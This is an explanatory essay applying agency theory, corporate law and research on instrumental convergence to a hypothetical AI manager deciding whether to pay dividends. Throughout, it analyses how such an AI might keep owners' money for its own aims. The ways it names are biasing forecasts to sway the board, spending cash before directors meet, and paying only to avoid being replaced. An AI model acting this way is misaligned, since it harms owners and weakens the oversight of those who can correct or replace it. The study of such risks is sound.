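# Why an AI running a firm might withhold payouts from its owners, and what would make it pay

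## Payouts, managers and owners

Once a firm has paid its bills, it can transfer the remaining money to its owners, which is a payout, or keep it, which is retention. A company with shareholders can make a payout by paying a dividend, which is a set amount per share, or by buying back shares from holders who want to sell. The owner of a small unincorporated business takes a payout by withdrawing money from the business account. Profit counts as retained whether the firm leaves it on deposit or spends it on machines, computers or another company.

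Managers usually make or shape this choice, and in most large firms the managers and the owners are different people who want different things. Economists have studied that conflict for decades. A newer version of it involves an AI manager, an AI system that makes a firm's main operating and financial decisions. The worry is that the conflict would remain even though such a system has no use for a bonus or a corner office. An AI with almost any goal could find money more useful inside the firm than outside it.

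### One year's money

Suppose a small printing firm takes in $1,000,000 over a year. Wages, paper, rent, power and tax come to $800,000, all paid in cash within the year, which leaves a profit of $200,000. The manager spends $90,000 of it on a new press that should earn about 15% a year. The owners could earn about 8% on other investments of similar risk, so 8% is the firm's cost of capital, the return a project has to reach to justify funding it with the owners' money. The press is the only project on the manager's list that should reach it.

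That leaves $110,000. Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, called this free cash flow, the cash left after a firm has funded every project that earns at least its cost of capital. The manager leaves $30,000 of it in the bank in case winter is slow and pays the owners the other $80,000, which is the year's payout. Retention is $120,000, counting the press and the money left in the bank.

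The manager could instead spend the $80,000 on a second press that will earn only 3%. Next year revenue would rise, the firm would hire another printer, and a visitor would think it was thriving. The owners would receive nothing, and their $80,000 would earn $2,400 over the year instead of the $6,400 it could have earned elsewhere. They wouldn't have lost the money outright, since they would still own the firm that owns the press, but they couldn't spend it.

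The $30,000 in the bank is harder to judge. A cushion that keeps the firm from missing a payroll is worth having even if it earns little interest. An outsider can't easily tell whether the right cushion is $30,000 or $110,000, and much of the room for withholding money comes from that uncertainty.

A missed dividend is an annoyance for an owner who also has a salary, but it would matter much more to someone with no other income. If AI systems come to do most paid work, many households may have to live on what they own, such as shares, a pension fund or a stake in a public fund. They could run short of money even while the firms they own were enormously productive. Any one owner who needs cash can sell some shares, but the cash comes from the buyer, not the firm, and the buyer pays because the firm may make payouts later. If investors became convinced that a firm would never pay anyone, they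 would have very little reason to buy its shares.

### Who decides

A company's board of directors, which shareholders elect to oversee the business, normally decides on payouts. Delaware's rules matter most in the United States because more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered there (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). Under the Delaware Code's *Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum*, the board manages the company's affairs or directs the people who do.

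Under the dividend rules in the same statute, in the subchapter of the Delaware Code that opens with *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*, directors "may declare and pay dividends" but don't have to. They may also put money that is available for dividends into a reserve "for any proper purpose". The Delaware law firm Morris Nichols reads the power to declare dividends as the board's alone, although a company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, can limit it. Ordinary shareholders have no right to a dividend, according to the teaching text Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 170*. Holders of preferred shares can have one by contract.

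The rules on personal liability also give nervous directors a reason to keep the money, even if they have no ambitions for it. A company may pay dividends only out of its surplus (roughly, what its assets are worth beyond its debts and a fixed sum of capital) or out of recent profits. Directors who wilfully or negligently break that rule can owe the full amount, with interest, for up to six years afterwards. The dividend provisions of the Delaware Code contain no matching penalty for directors who could have paid but chose not to. A majority of shareholders can usually vote directors out without giving a reason, but that is an indirect way to get a dividend, and thousands of small shareholders will struggle to organise it.

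An AI can't sit on such a board, because every director must be a natural person. It could still keep money from the owners by other means.

The mildest way for an AI to hold back payouts is to advise against them. Directors usually judge how much cash a firm needs from forecasts and accounts that others prepare. The Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and outside experts. It is doubtful whether an AI counts as an officer, employee or expert, but it has the same influence if it keeps the records or drafts the report that a human finance chief signs. Without lying, the AI at the printing firm could base the budget on an unusually bad winter and recommend holding the whole $110,000. A board with no forecast of its own would find that hard to dispute.

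The AI could also spend the cash before the board meets. Boards leave ordinary purchases to whoever runs the business day to day, and a second press can pass for an ordinary purchase. Buying the press swaps one asset for another, so the firm's surplus on paper is unchanged and the board may still lawfully declare a dividend, but the firm would have to borrow or sell something to pay it. AI agents already run small businesses with some of this freedom. In *On Running a Real Business*, the AI agent Luna described approving stock orders for a San Francisco shop without prior human approval. Skyfall AI has a system running three small online businesses under spending rules that a human owner sets.

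Finally, an AI could decide payouts itself. A sole owner can allow this in practice by giving an agent control of the bank account and rarely checking it. Delaware may put such an arrangement into law. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage during a supervised 30-month trial. Both writers back the plan. Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the project, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. The company could hold and dispose of property at the agent's direction. Its one owner would have to keep it adequately capitalised or risk losing protection from its debts.

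That duty moves money from the owner into the firm, and Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe none that moves it the other way. An AI manager in this position would have a legitimate reason to keep cash, since a thinly funded company puts its owner at risk. None of this is law yet. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house, and Quinn reported that in mid-November 2026 it was still a draft that nobody had introduced. Other states may go in the opposite direction. Ohio legislators have introduced a bill that would bar AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers.

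### Why human managers resist paying

Managers' discretion matters only if they want to use it against the owners. Jensen argued that they often do, and most discussion of the subject still uses the framing of his 1986 paper.

The argument is that a payout reduces a manager's power by leaving the manager less money to direct. It also makes the manager more dependent on outsiders. A firm with plenty of cash can fund its next large project itself, but a firm that has paid out its cash must go to investors or banks, who will examine the plan, ask for better terms and perhaps refuse.

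Managers also gain from size itself. Executives' pay tends to rise with sales, whether or not the extra sales earn a decent return. Firms often reward middle managers with promotions instead of yearly bonuses, and promotions need vacant posts, which a growing firm creates. Cutting back abolishes posts and threatens the careers of everyone whose project gets cancelled, so those people resist it.

On this account, the problem is worst in firms that make a lot of money and have few good uses for it. A mature firm with a protected market has plenty of free cash flow, whereas a fast-growing firm with excellent projects has none and regularly has to raise money from investors anyway. A mature firm's managers can announce a higher dividend to reassure the owners, but Jensen considered this a weak promise because managers can cut the dividend later. He preferred debt, which lenders can enforce in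 court.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and the oil companies expanded. Then consumption fell, interest rates and exploration costs rose, and the industry had too many refineries and too much oil in reserve, but profits on what it already owned stayed high. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, more than a quarter of the total for the top 200 firms in a business magazine's survey. By Jensen's reasoning, they should have shrunk and paid the money out. Instead they kept exploring, although estimates in the paper valued what they found at between under 60 cents and 90 cents per dollar spent. They also bought unrelated businesses. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office equipment maker.

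These managers may just have been wrong about oil. They had watched the price rise tenfold, and an executive who sincerely expected it to keep rising would have drilled too. Jensen cites a study by McConnell and Muscarella, who found that between 1975 and 1981 an oil company's shares tended to fall when it announced more exploration spending, whereas other industrial firms' shares tended to rise on news of more investment. This is good evidence that investors doubted the drilling during the boom and managers went ahead anyway. It is weaker evidence about the managers' motives, since either optimism about their own projects or a liking for power would have led them to drill.

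Human managers do not keep all of a firm's cash either. *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025) reports that companies that have reached the payout stage dominate the public stock markets by both value and earnings. Managers tend to resist paying, but in mature listed firms something evidently overcomes that resistance much of the time.

### Which motives an AI would share

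People usually explain a manager's reluctance to make payouts by pointing to the manager's own pay, perks, prestige and job security. Jensen's paper doesn't mention perks or prestige, but they are also reasons executives like large companies. An AI manager may have no personal wants of this kind, but whether that removes the problem depends on a distinction between two sorts of goal.

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. If a woman saves up for a train ticket to visit her sister, we can treat seeing her sister as the final goal and getting the ticket as an instrumental one. She would stop wanting the ticket if her sister came to see her instead.

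Perks are the easiest motive to rule out, because an AI can't enjoy a company jet. Prestige mostly stops mattering too, although a good reputation with suppliers and lenders would remain useful to any manager. An AI wouldn't want a higher salary, but it could still have the incentive to grow the firm that Jensen saw in executive pay. An owner recreates that incentive by telling an AI to maximise revenue, and a developer does so by rewarding it in training for making businesses bigger. Promotions stop mattering to the extent that software replaces the middle managers who were hoping for them.

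Job security would still matter to an AI, though not for the income that partly concerns a human executive who fears dismissal. If the owners replace the AI this year, it can't carry out its plan for next year, so staying in place is useful to it for almost any plan. It would have a similar reason to avoid investors' scrutiny, because a manager with its own cash doesn't have to persuade anybody to fund its plans. Jensen's argument begins with command over resources, which human managers already wanted largely as a means to other ends, so an AI could want it too.

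An AI manager with no personal wants, no bank account of its own and no retirement to plan for also lacks a reason to pay dividends that many human executives have. These executives own shares in the firms they run, so they receive part of each dividend, and they will one day retire and want to spend it. In the heavily indebted buyouts that Jensen admired, top managers frequently held 15 to 20% of the shares.

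A footnote in Jensen's paper comes closest to the AI case. It describes Gordon Donaldson's study of twelve large American companies. Donaldson concluded that their managers were trying to maximise "corporate wealth", which he defined as "the aggregate purchasing power available to management for strategic purposes", rather than the value of the firm to its shareholders. Because that definition doesn't include salaries or perks, it would describe an AI manager equally well, whatever the purpose of its strategy.

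## The argument that almost any goal favours keeping the money

Researchers worried about advanced AI reached an idea much like Donaldson's by asking what they could predict about a very capable machine without knowing its goal.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that however harmless their goals, advanced AI systems would share certain tendencies unless their designers took care to prevent it, including a tendency to acquire resources. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot needs computers to run on and would benefit from buying chess books and hiring tutors, so it has a reason to acquire money even though its goal is to play chess.

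In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals will tend to share some instrumental ones, a claim he called instrumental convergence. These shared goals include gaining resources, surviving, keeping one's present goals, reasoning better and having better technology. An AI that cared only about counting the grains of sand on one island could still use more energy and computing power. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so an AI manager wouldn't come to care about the firm's owners just by being intelligent.

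Bostrom was thinking of superintelligent machines that might colonise space, but his argument fits a firm more naturally in some ways, because money is about as general-purpose as a resource can be and a firm's manager already has it.

### The argument applied to a firm

For an AI manager deciding on a payout, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The manager has some final goal, and it does whatever it expects to serve that goal best.
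2. Money under its control helps with almost any goal, because money buys labour, equipment, computing power and advice.
3. The manager can pay out next year any money it keeps this year. It can't recall money it has already paid.
4. Keeping the money therefore leaves open everything that paying would allow, and other uses besides. Unless delay has a cost, keeping is at least as good as paying.
5. For most goals it makes no difference in itself whether the owners have received anything, and paying them brings the manager no other benefit large enough to matter.
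6. So for almost any goal the manager keeps the money, and next year it faces the same choice with the same reasons.

The argument is mainly that keeping money leaves a manager with more options. If the printing firm's manager holds the spare $80,000 through December, it can still pay the owners in January, buy a second press, or keep holding the money. Once it has paid the owners, it can only ask for the money back, and they may refuse.

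The exception for delay is large. An owner with rent due this month is worse off if the payment comes in January, and a manager will count that against delaying only if it cares about the owner.

### The payout condition

Suppose the firm has cash C and the manager pays out an amount D. The money that stays behind, C − D, advances the manager's objective by some amount V(C − D). Each unit the owners receive may also count for something in its own right. Call that λ, the payout weight. And each unit paid may help the manager indirectly, for instance by making the owners less likely to replace it. Call that π, the side benefit of paying. The manager's total is then

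V(C − D) + λD + πD.

Paying one more unit adds λ + π to this total. It also takes one unit away from the money in the firm, and the manager loses whatever that last unit was worth to it. Call the loss q, the value of retained capital. The manager gains by paying another unit if λ + π is greater than q, and it loses if λ + π is smaller. Settling ties in the owners' favour gives the payout condition: pay when

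λ + π ≥ q.

All three quantities are in the units of the manager's own goal, whatever that is. Imagine that the printing firm's AI wants to print as many books as it can and that a book costs $5 to print. A dollar kept in the firm is worth a fifth of a book, so q is 0.2. The AI places no value on the owners' income, so λ is zero. Suppose that paying out the $80,000 would lower the chance that the owners replace the AI by 5 percentage points, and that a replacement would mean 100,000 fewer books. The payment would save 5,000 books on average, or 0.0625 of a book per dollar. That is less than 0.2, so the AI would keep the money. If the payment lowered the chance by 20 percentage points, it would save 20,000 books on average, or 0.25 of a book per dollar, and the AI would pay even though λ is zero.

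If money helps with almost any goal, q is above zero. If the manager is indifferent to the owners, λ is zero, and if paying brings no other benefit, π is zero or close to it. When λ and π are both zero and q is above zero, the manager never pays.

The option argument sets a lower bound on q. A unit kept this year is worth at least what the manager would get from paying it out next year, so if waiting has no downside and nothing else changes, q can't be lower than λ + π. Even a manager that cares a great deal about its owners then has no reason to prefer paying today, and is at most indifferent between paying and waiting. If the manager instead values a payment made a year late at only 90% of one made now, the lower bound falls to 0.9(λ + π), and the manager will pay at once unless it has another use for the money that it values more than paying.

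### A model of resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) puts Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. Its model divides the world into regions. At each step the agent shares out a pool of resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it has assigned there. Its actions use up resources, produce them, or both. The agent scores the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total score.

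Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three theorems about a region from which an agent could extract resources. In their model, more resources never hurt the agent, since it can leave them unused. For a firm run by an AI, the region would be the owners' households, and the resource would be money that would otherwise go to them.

If an agent doesn't care what happens in the region and can extract resources there without any lasting loss, at least one of its best plans includes doing so. If those resources would also let it achieve more elsewhere, all of its best plans include extracting them.

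The third theorem allows the agent to care somewhat about the region whose resources it might take. If Δu is the most that the state of the region can matter to the agent's total score, every best plan still takes the resources when they raise the score elsewhere by more than Δu. This matches the payout condition without π, under which the manager keeps the money when it does more for the manager's other aims than it would be worth to the manager in the owners' hands. A little concern for the owners therefore doesn't guarantee them a payout. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of a toy universe of ones and zeros, in which the agent wants ones and values them more in some regions than in others. It will burn a one in a region it values slightly if the energy lets it make a one in a region it values more.

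The model has no penalty for delay, because the agent scores only the final state of the world. Other people appear in it only through what the agent can predict about the results of its actions. To account for owners who sack a stingy manager, the model would need a penalty for keeping the money, which amounts to putting π back in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that their agent would trade and cooperate with people as long as it gained more from doing so than from the alternatives.

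Resources have no value of their own in the model. An agent that ends up with resources it could have used for something it valued has wasted them. So the theorems describe a manager that keeps money to spend it on something other than the owners, rather than to hoard it.

### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives "almost any goal" a precise meaning. It uses a standard model from machine learning called a Markov decision process, in which the world has a finite number of states. The agent repeatedly acts, moves to a new state and collects that state's reward. A list of rewards for all the states represents a goal, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

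There are infinitely many such lists, so nobody can count how many favour each action. Turner and colleagues instead take one list and shuffle which states get which rewards. They say that one action beats another for most goals if, for every starting list, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second.

The proof considers a choice between left and right, where going right opens up a copy of everything that going left opens up, plus something extra. For any goal that makes left strictly better, swapping the rewards on the left with those of their copies on the right gives a goal that makes right strictly better. Every goal that favours left is therefore paired with one that favours right, and the extra options can only increase right's advantage.

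Turner and colleagues similarly define power as how well an agent could do from a given state, on average across goals, not counting the reward for its current state. If each state's reward is drawn at random, evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state that offers a choice of two places to stay for good has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

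The results fit best where an action is irreversible and the two choices lead to separate futures, which is roughly the situation of a manager deciding on a dividend. Suppose the printing firm's AI must decide today. If it keeps the $80,000, it can end up with a second press, a bookbinding business or a bigger bank balance. If it pays the money out, the only outcome is that the owners are $80,000 richer and the firm is as it was. Suppose also that the AI's goal is chosen at random by scoring these four outcomes, and that any four scores are equally likely to be assigned in any order. Each outcome is then equally likely to get the top score, so keeping the money is best for three goals in four.

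The scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to payout and three uses for retained money in 24 ways. Payout scores highest in six of them, and one of the uses for retained money scores highest in the other 18, so retention is best for three goals in four. If retention led to nine outcomes instead of three, it would be best for nine goals in ten.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, reached the same fraction for the toy world in the earlier paper. An agent there can settle permanently in any of four places, one of which is a dead end that stands for shutdown. The earlier paper had proved that avoiding the dead end is best for at least half of all shuffles if the agent cares about its average reward over the long run, and Turner and Tadepalli raised that to at least three-quarters. The share may be much higher in a richer world. They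 suggest that perhaps only one goal in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

The printing example favours the owners more than the option argument does, because it assumes that if the AI keeps the money today, it can never pay it out. If the AI could pay next year and didn't mind the wait, even a goal that ranked payout highest would give it no reason to pay now.

These theorems cover optimal agents in finite worlds. Real AI systems are not optimal, and in most real tasks they can't see the whole state of the world. The theorems also don't prove that agents hoard. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents which give later rewards nearly full weight tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

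### Gallow's random desires

Gallow ran a similar exercise in *Instrumental Divergence* and found the argument much less convincing. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we know nothing about, and draws those desires at random. No outcome is more likely than any other to please Sia, and learning how much Sia likes one outcome gives no information about how much Sia likes the rest.

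In a single decision between two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. Sia can have desires about anything, including the act itself, so an AI manager of this kind might simply like having paid its owners. If nothing came after the choice between paying the owners and keeping the money, the AI would be equally likely to prefer either.

The odds change when one choice leads to further choices. In Gallow's example, Sia can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If many prizes are still to come, Sia will very probably wait on the first day, because the first prize has an even chance of beating any one later prize but is unlikely to beat them all. The printing firm's AI is in the same position, since paying the owners has to beat every use of the money that keeping it leaves open.

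Gallow distinguishes a bias towards having more choices later from a bias towards acquiring resources, and finds no general bias of the second kind. This is a serious objection to most of what Bostrom had in mind. But a payout decision is one of the cases in which the two overlap, because the manager keeps its later choices by keeping the money. Gallow's results therefore support the argument about payouts better than they support Bostrom's.

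Another of Gallow's games shows where the argument could go wrong. Sia can choose safety, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Taking those later choices into account favours the roulette. An AI manager with the same bias might stake the firm on a venture that would open up many more options if it worked. The owners would get no payout whether the manager gambled the cash or kept it, but they would much rather it kept the cash.

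Random desires also produce a separate bias towards acts that leave less to chance, which may favour paying. A dividend is complete once paid, while what happens to retained money depends on markets and many later decisions. In an online exchange with critics, Gallow accepted that the two biases can conflict and had no general rule for which would be stronger.

The argument fails completely for goals that depend on speed. Gallow describes an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It has no use for a hoard of resources, since building one would delay the milk. An AI manager that wanted to get money to its owners quickly would likewise have no reason to hoard it.

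### Options that nobody can rank

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) comes closest to proving the option argument itself. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position offers everything that another does and more, it serves every goal at least as well, and an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to choose it. If the range is wider in every direction, almost every agent that has any preferences between outcomes will choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might widen the range in this way, but admits that the claim that they help with every goal involves some idealisation.

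Gallow complains that results like these are nearly true by definition. Having an extra ability can't do any harm if it requires no sacrifice, but the same is true of having birthday candles, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to collect those. Tarsney replies that idealised results can still be informative. Economists and philosophers make good use of the theorem that free information never hurts, although information is rarely free. In a firm, at least, people can investigate the assumption that the manager sacrifices nothing by keeping the $80,000. Whether it holds depends on the owners, the law and the manager's own goal.

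The more damaging part of Tarsney's paper is a proof that no ranking of positions by power can cover every pair and still predict which of the two a random agent is more likely to choose. A version with four possible outcomes shows why. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving each of the other three with a one in three chance. In the other, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one in two, leaving each of the others with a one in six chance.

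An agent that is easy to please fully likes three of the outcomes and hates the fourth. It prefers the position that lets it rule out the fourth, which guarantees it a good result, because the other position leaves a one-in-six chance of the bad one. An agent that is hard to please wants only one outcome. It prefers the position that lets it make that outcome more likely, which gives it a chance of one in two instead of one in three. Neither position is more powerful in a way that lets an outsider predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals.

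According to the option argument, keeping the money leaves every option open, but a manager whose owners have dismissed it can't pay them next year or do anything else with the money. A dividend might protect an AI manager from dismissal, while retained cash might give it a better chance at some ambitious project. A manager that would be content with almost any future in which it kept its post may well pay, while one that cares only about the project may keep the money and risk dismissal.

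Tarsney thinks that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative in a crowded world, where seeking power is risky and closes off other things an agent might want. An AI running a printing firm is in such a world, with customers, competitors, a bank and owners who have lawyers.

### Useful money and what an agent would do for it

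Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if money would help agents with many different goals, it doesn't follow that those agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow similarly thinks that being a billionaire would be useful but not worth the time it would take to become one.

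Neither point applies easily to a dividend. A bank robber has to take money from somebody else, and a would-be billionaire has to give up years of other pursuits. The printing firm's AI already has the $80,000 in the firm's account from ordinary sales. Keeping it takes no effort, and Delaware law allows a board to do so. Even an AI with decent scruples could judge it prudent to keep the money for another year.

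An agent with scruples may still pay the owners, because their interests may be among the things it values, in which case λ is above zero. Whether it pays them depends on how much it values their interests relative to its other values.

Thorstad also objects to the counting of goals. In the toy world of Turner and colleagues, shutdown is a single dead end. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent can wander around counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. But a sensible agent would probably see that one sheep-counting state is much like another. If so, the number of states is not good evidence of what the agent would do, and we could not rely on a Dreamland to make AI safe.

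The same trick works on the printing firm. Suppose the AI can pay the $80,000 in nine ways, which differ only in the wording of the letter to the owners. Nine of the twelve outcomes are now payouts, so payout is best for three goals in four. This should persuade nobody, since the nine payouts are nearly identical. The original list has a similar weakness, because an AI that likes a second press will probably like the bookbinding business too. If it always scored the three uses of retained money alike, they would count as one outcome, and the share of goals that favour retention would fall to a half.

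The option argument holds however many letters there are to choose from, because an AI that keeps the money can send any of them next year.

### A trained manager's goals

Thorstad's deeper objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values Thorstad places on these two acts would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad nearly became one. Upbringing made the actual values far more likely than the swapped ones, and training should do something similar for an AI.

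This seems right, and others partly accept it. Gallow calls it a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something random, but then sets the concern aside. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage agents to seek power in harmful ways.

A manager's goals would not be drawn at random, but they still might not favour the owners. Training that rewards growth would make money inside the firm especially useful to the manager. Developers could also train an AI to care about what owners receive, which would raise λ. Three in four is therefore not an estimate for real AI managers, and the true share could be higher or lower.

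Thorstad has some evidence that training can produce sensible values. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. The refusal is mildly encouraging about the risk of catastrophe, though a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how it would act. It is barely relevant to dividends, because almost everyone can see that it's wrong to give everyone tumours, whereas reasonable finance chiefs could disagree about how much cash a small printing firm should keep in reserve. An AI could favour a large reserve every year without overriding any moral objection.

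### Why payouts need a weaker claim

The argument Thorstad criticises has to show that AI systems would seek power even if doing so permanently disempowered humanity. An AI manager can deprive the firm's owners of income without disempowering humanity, being superintelligent or breaking the law.

Owners have reason to worry even if the tendency to withhold payouts is far from universal. If investors thought there was an even chance that a firm's AI would never pay out anything, the firm's shares would be worth roughly half of what they would fetch if payouts were certain, even if the firm were profitable and its accounts honest.

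The strongest part of the argument is conditional. An AI manager has no reason to pay its owners today if it places no value on their having the money, gains nothing else by paying them and loses nothing by waiting. This is true whatever its final goal is, so it doesn't depend on whether goals are random or how the outcomes are listed. We can't learn from the theorems how often real managers would meet those conditions, and most of the disagreement between Bostrom's critics and defenders also applies to that question.

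The conditions can also fail by small amounts, and whether the AI pays then depends on the size of q. Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to count them again and again. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that claims like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal, and it's hard to say whether the thousandth recount promotes this one. If it does, but only very slightly, an AI with λ and π at exactly zero would keep the firm's money to pay for recounts, while even the faintest preference for satisfied owners would make it pay them. An AI with large plans for the money could care much more about its owners and still pay them nothing.

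## Why cash inside the firm can be worth more than cash outside

The option argument assumes that a manager loses the use of whatever it pays to the owners. In 1961, Merton Miller and Franco Modigliani described conditions under which the manager loses nothing, because a firm that has paid out its spare cash can raise the same amount by selling new shares. Most of a manager's reasons for holding on to cash, including the legitimate ones, arise because real firms don't fully meet those conditions.

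### Paying money out and raising it again

Suppose the printing firm has 10,000 shares and is worth $800,000, including $80,000 in spare cash. The AI manager wants to spend that cash on a binding line worth exactly what it costs. If the manager keeps the cash to buy the line, the owners' shares are worth $800,000 in total.

If the manager pays out the $80,000 instead, the owners have the cash and a firm worth $720,000, or $72 a share. The manager then sells 1,111 new shares at $72, raises $80,000 and buys the binding line. The firm is worth $800,000 again, and the new shareholders own a tenth of it. The original owners have $720,000 in shares and $80,000 in cash, so they are as rich as they would have been without the dividend, and the manager gets its binding line in both cases.

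Miller and Modigliani had published a similar theorem in 1958 about the mix of debt and shares. Chicago Booth's *Why Merton Miller Remains Misunderstood* explains it with a story about the baseball player Yogi Berra, who was particularly hungry and asked for his pizza to be cut into 12 slices instead of six. A dividend that the firm matches by selling new shares likewise divides the same total value differently.

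An AI that only wants to print books, and can replace each dollar it pays out by selling shares, loses nothing when it pays a dividend. Its q in the payout condition is zero, so even a very small λ or π would make it pay. A manager that cares only about the owners' wealth has no preference between paying out cash and keeping it, because a dollar is worth the same to the owners inside or outside the firm.

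*MM, Coase, and Corporate Finance* (DeAngelo and Karpoff, 2026) lists the conditions that the Modigliani-Miller theorem requires. The firm's investment plans are fixed, and there are no taxes. Share prices reflect everything that anyone knows about the firm, including what only its managers know. Investors trade without costs, none of them can move prices, and no firm is the only supplier of a type of security that investors want. The information condition is especially hard to meet when an AI manages the firm, since even the AI's developers may not know what it plans to do.

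### What outside money costs

Selling shares is expensive. According to *Free Cash-Flow, Issuance Costs and Stock Volatility*, by Décamps, Mariotti and colleagues, a listed company that issues more shares spends an average of 7.1% of the proceeds on the sale. At that rate, the printing firm would have to sell about $86,100 of shares to end up with $80,000.

A manager acting purely for the owners would compare that $6,100 with the cost of holding the cash. If the firm's account pays one percentage point less than the owners could get on an equally safe deposit, keeping the money in the firm costs them $800 a year. The owners are then better off when the manager keeps it if the chance that the firm will need it within the year is more than about 13%.

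Investors' ignorance can cost more than the fees. Myers and Majluf made this argument in 1984, and the printing firm can illustrate it. The firm has paid out its cash, then gets the chance to spend $80,000 on a project worth $90,000. The manager knows whether the rest of the firm is worth $900,000 or $500,000. Investors think the two are equally likely, so they value it at $700,000. They want about 10.1% of the firm for their $80,000.

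If the rest of the firm is really worth $900,000, that stake is worth about $100,000. The original owners would give away $20,000 to gain $10,000, so a loyal manager would drop the project. Investors can work this out too, so they conclude that a firm offering them shares is probably one of the $500,000 kind, and they offer less. With $80,000 in the bank, the manager could have funded the project without selling shares.

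DeAngelo, DeAngelo and Skinner (2008) combine this argument with Jensen's in *Corporate Payout Policy*. They argue that a firm should keep cash while it has good projects and investors would undervalue its shares, but that as the firm matures, Jensen's worry about waste usually outweighs these reasons for keeping cash. At a firm run by an AI, the undervaluation could be worse than usual if investors didn't know the AI's goals, or milder if the AI let them inspect all its records.

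Farre-Mensa, Michaely and Schmalz, in *Financing Payouts*, found that 43% of firms that make payouts also raise capital in the same year. Outside money, mostly debt, funds 31% of payouts by value, and firms could not have made 25% of payouts without it. Outside money can't be ruinously expensive for firms that raise it and make payouts year after year. But firms with good access to lenders are the most likely to do this, so we can learn little from these figures about a small business run by an AI that no bank has dealt with before.

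The projects so far are ones that investors would fund if they had the facts, but a manager with its own goal may also have projects that informed investors would turn down, such as the printing firm's second press. At 8%, the press's income of $2,400 a year is worth $30,000, so buying it for $80,000 destroys $50,000 of the owners' wealth. No lender would advance $80,000 with only the press to back the loan, and new shareholders would pay less for shares in a firm that was about to buy it. As Jensen pointed out, a manager can fund such projects without going to lenders or new shareholders if the firm has enough cash of its own.

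Retained cash is worth more to a manager whose plans are unpopular with investors than to one who is loyal to the owners. For the loyal manager, keeping a dollar in the firm might save a few cents in fees, or occasionally rescue a good project. An AI that wants to print as many books as possible may have no other way to pay for a press that investors won't fund. Yet both could give the board the same explanation, that outside money is expensive and the firm needs flexibility.

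A manager might also keep too much money because it overestimates its projects. DeAngelo and colleagues suggest that such overconfidence may explain investors' demands for payouts better than selfishness does. An AI that overestimated what a second press would earn would keep too much money even if it was trying to serve the owners.

### Money that never comes out

Miller and Modigliani's theorem, which people sometimes take to show that owners needn't care whether a firm pays dividends, doesn't cover a firm that hoards cash. The theorem holds investment fixed, and DeAngelo and Karpoff point out that the firm then can't change its cash balance. It can swap debt for shares, switch between dividends and repurchases, or raise its dividend and sell new shares to match, but it can't pay out less and keep the difference.

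DeAngelo and DeAngelo (2006), in *The Irrelevance of the MM Dividend Irrelevance Theorem*, let the firm keep some of its cash instead of paying it all out, and found that payouts then matter in the same way that investments do. A good project makes the owners richer only if the firm eventually gives them the proceeds. In *Payout Policy Pedagogy* (2007), they called the right policy "full payout" and argued that it should replace irrelevance as the starting point for teaching payout policy. They thought this rule was right even for firms whose managers have no selfish motives.

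In this theory, delaying a payout doesn't by itself harm the owners. If the printing firm invests the $80,000 at 8%, the return the owners could get elsewhere, and pays out the proceeds after ten years, the owners receive about $172,700, which is worth $80,000 today. For this reason, Magni disputes in *Relevance or irrelevance of retention for dividend policy irrelevance* that retention makes the theorem fail, and argues that the return on the retained money matters instead. If the money earned only 3%, the owners would receive about $107,500 after ten years, worth about $49,800 today.

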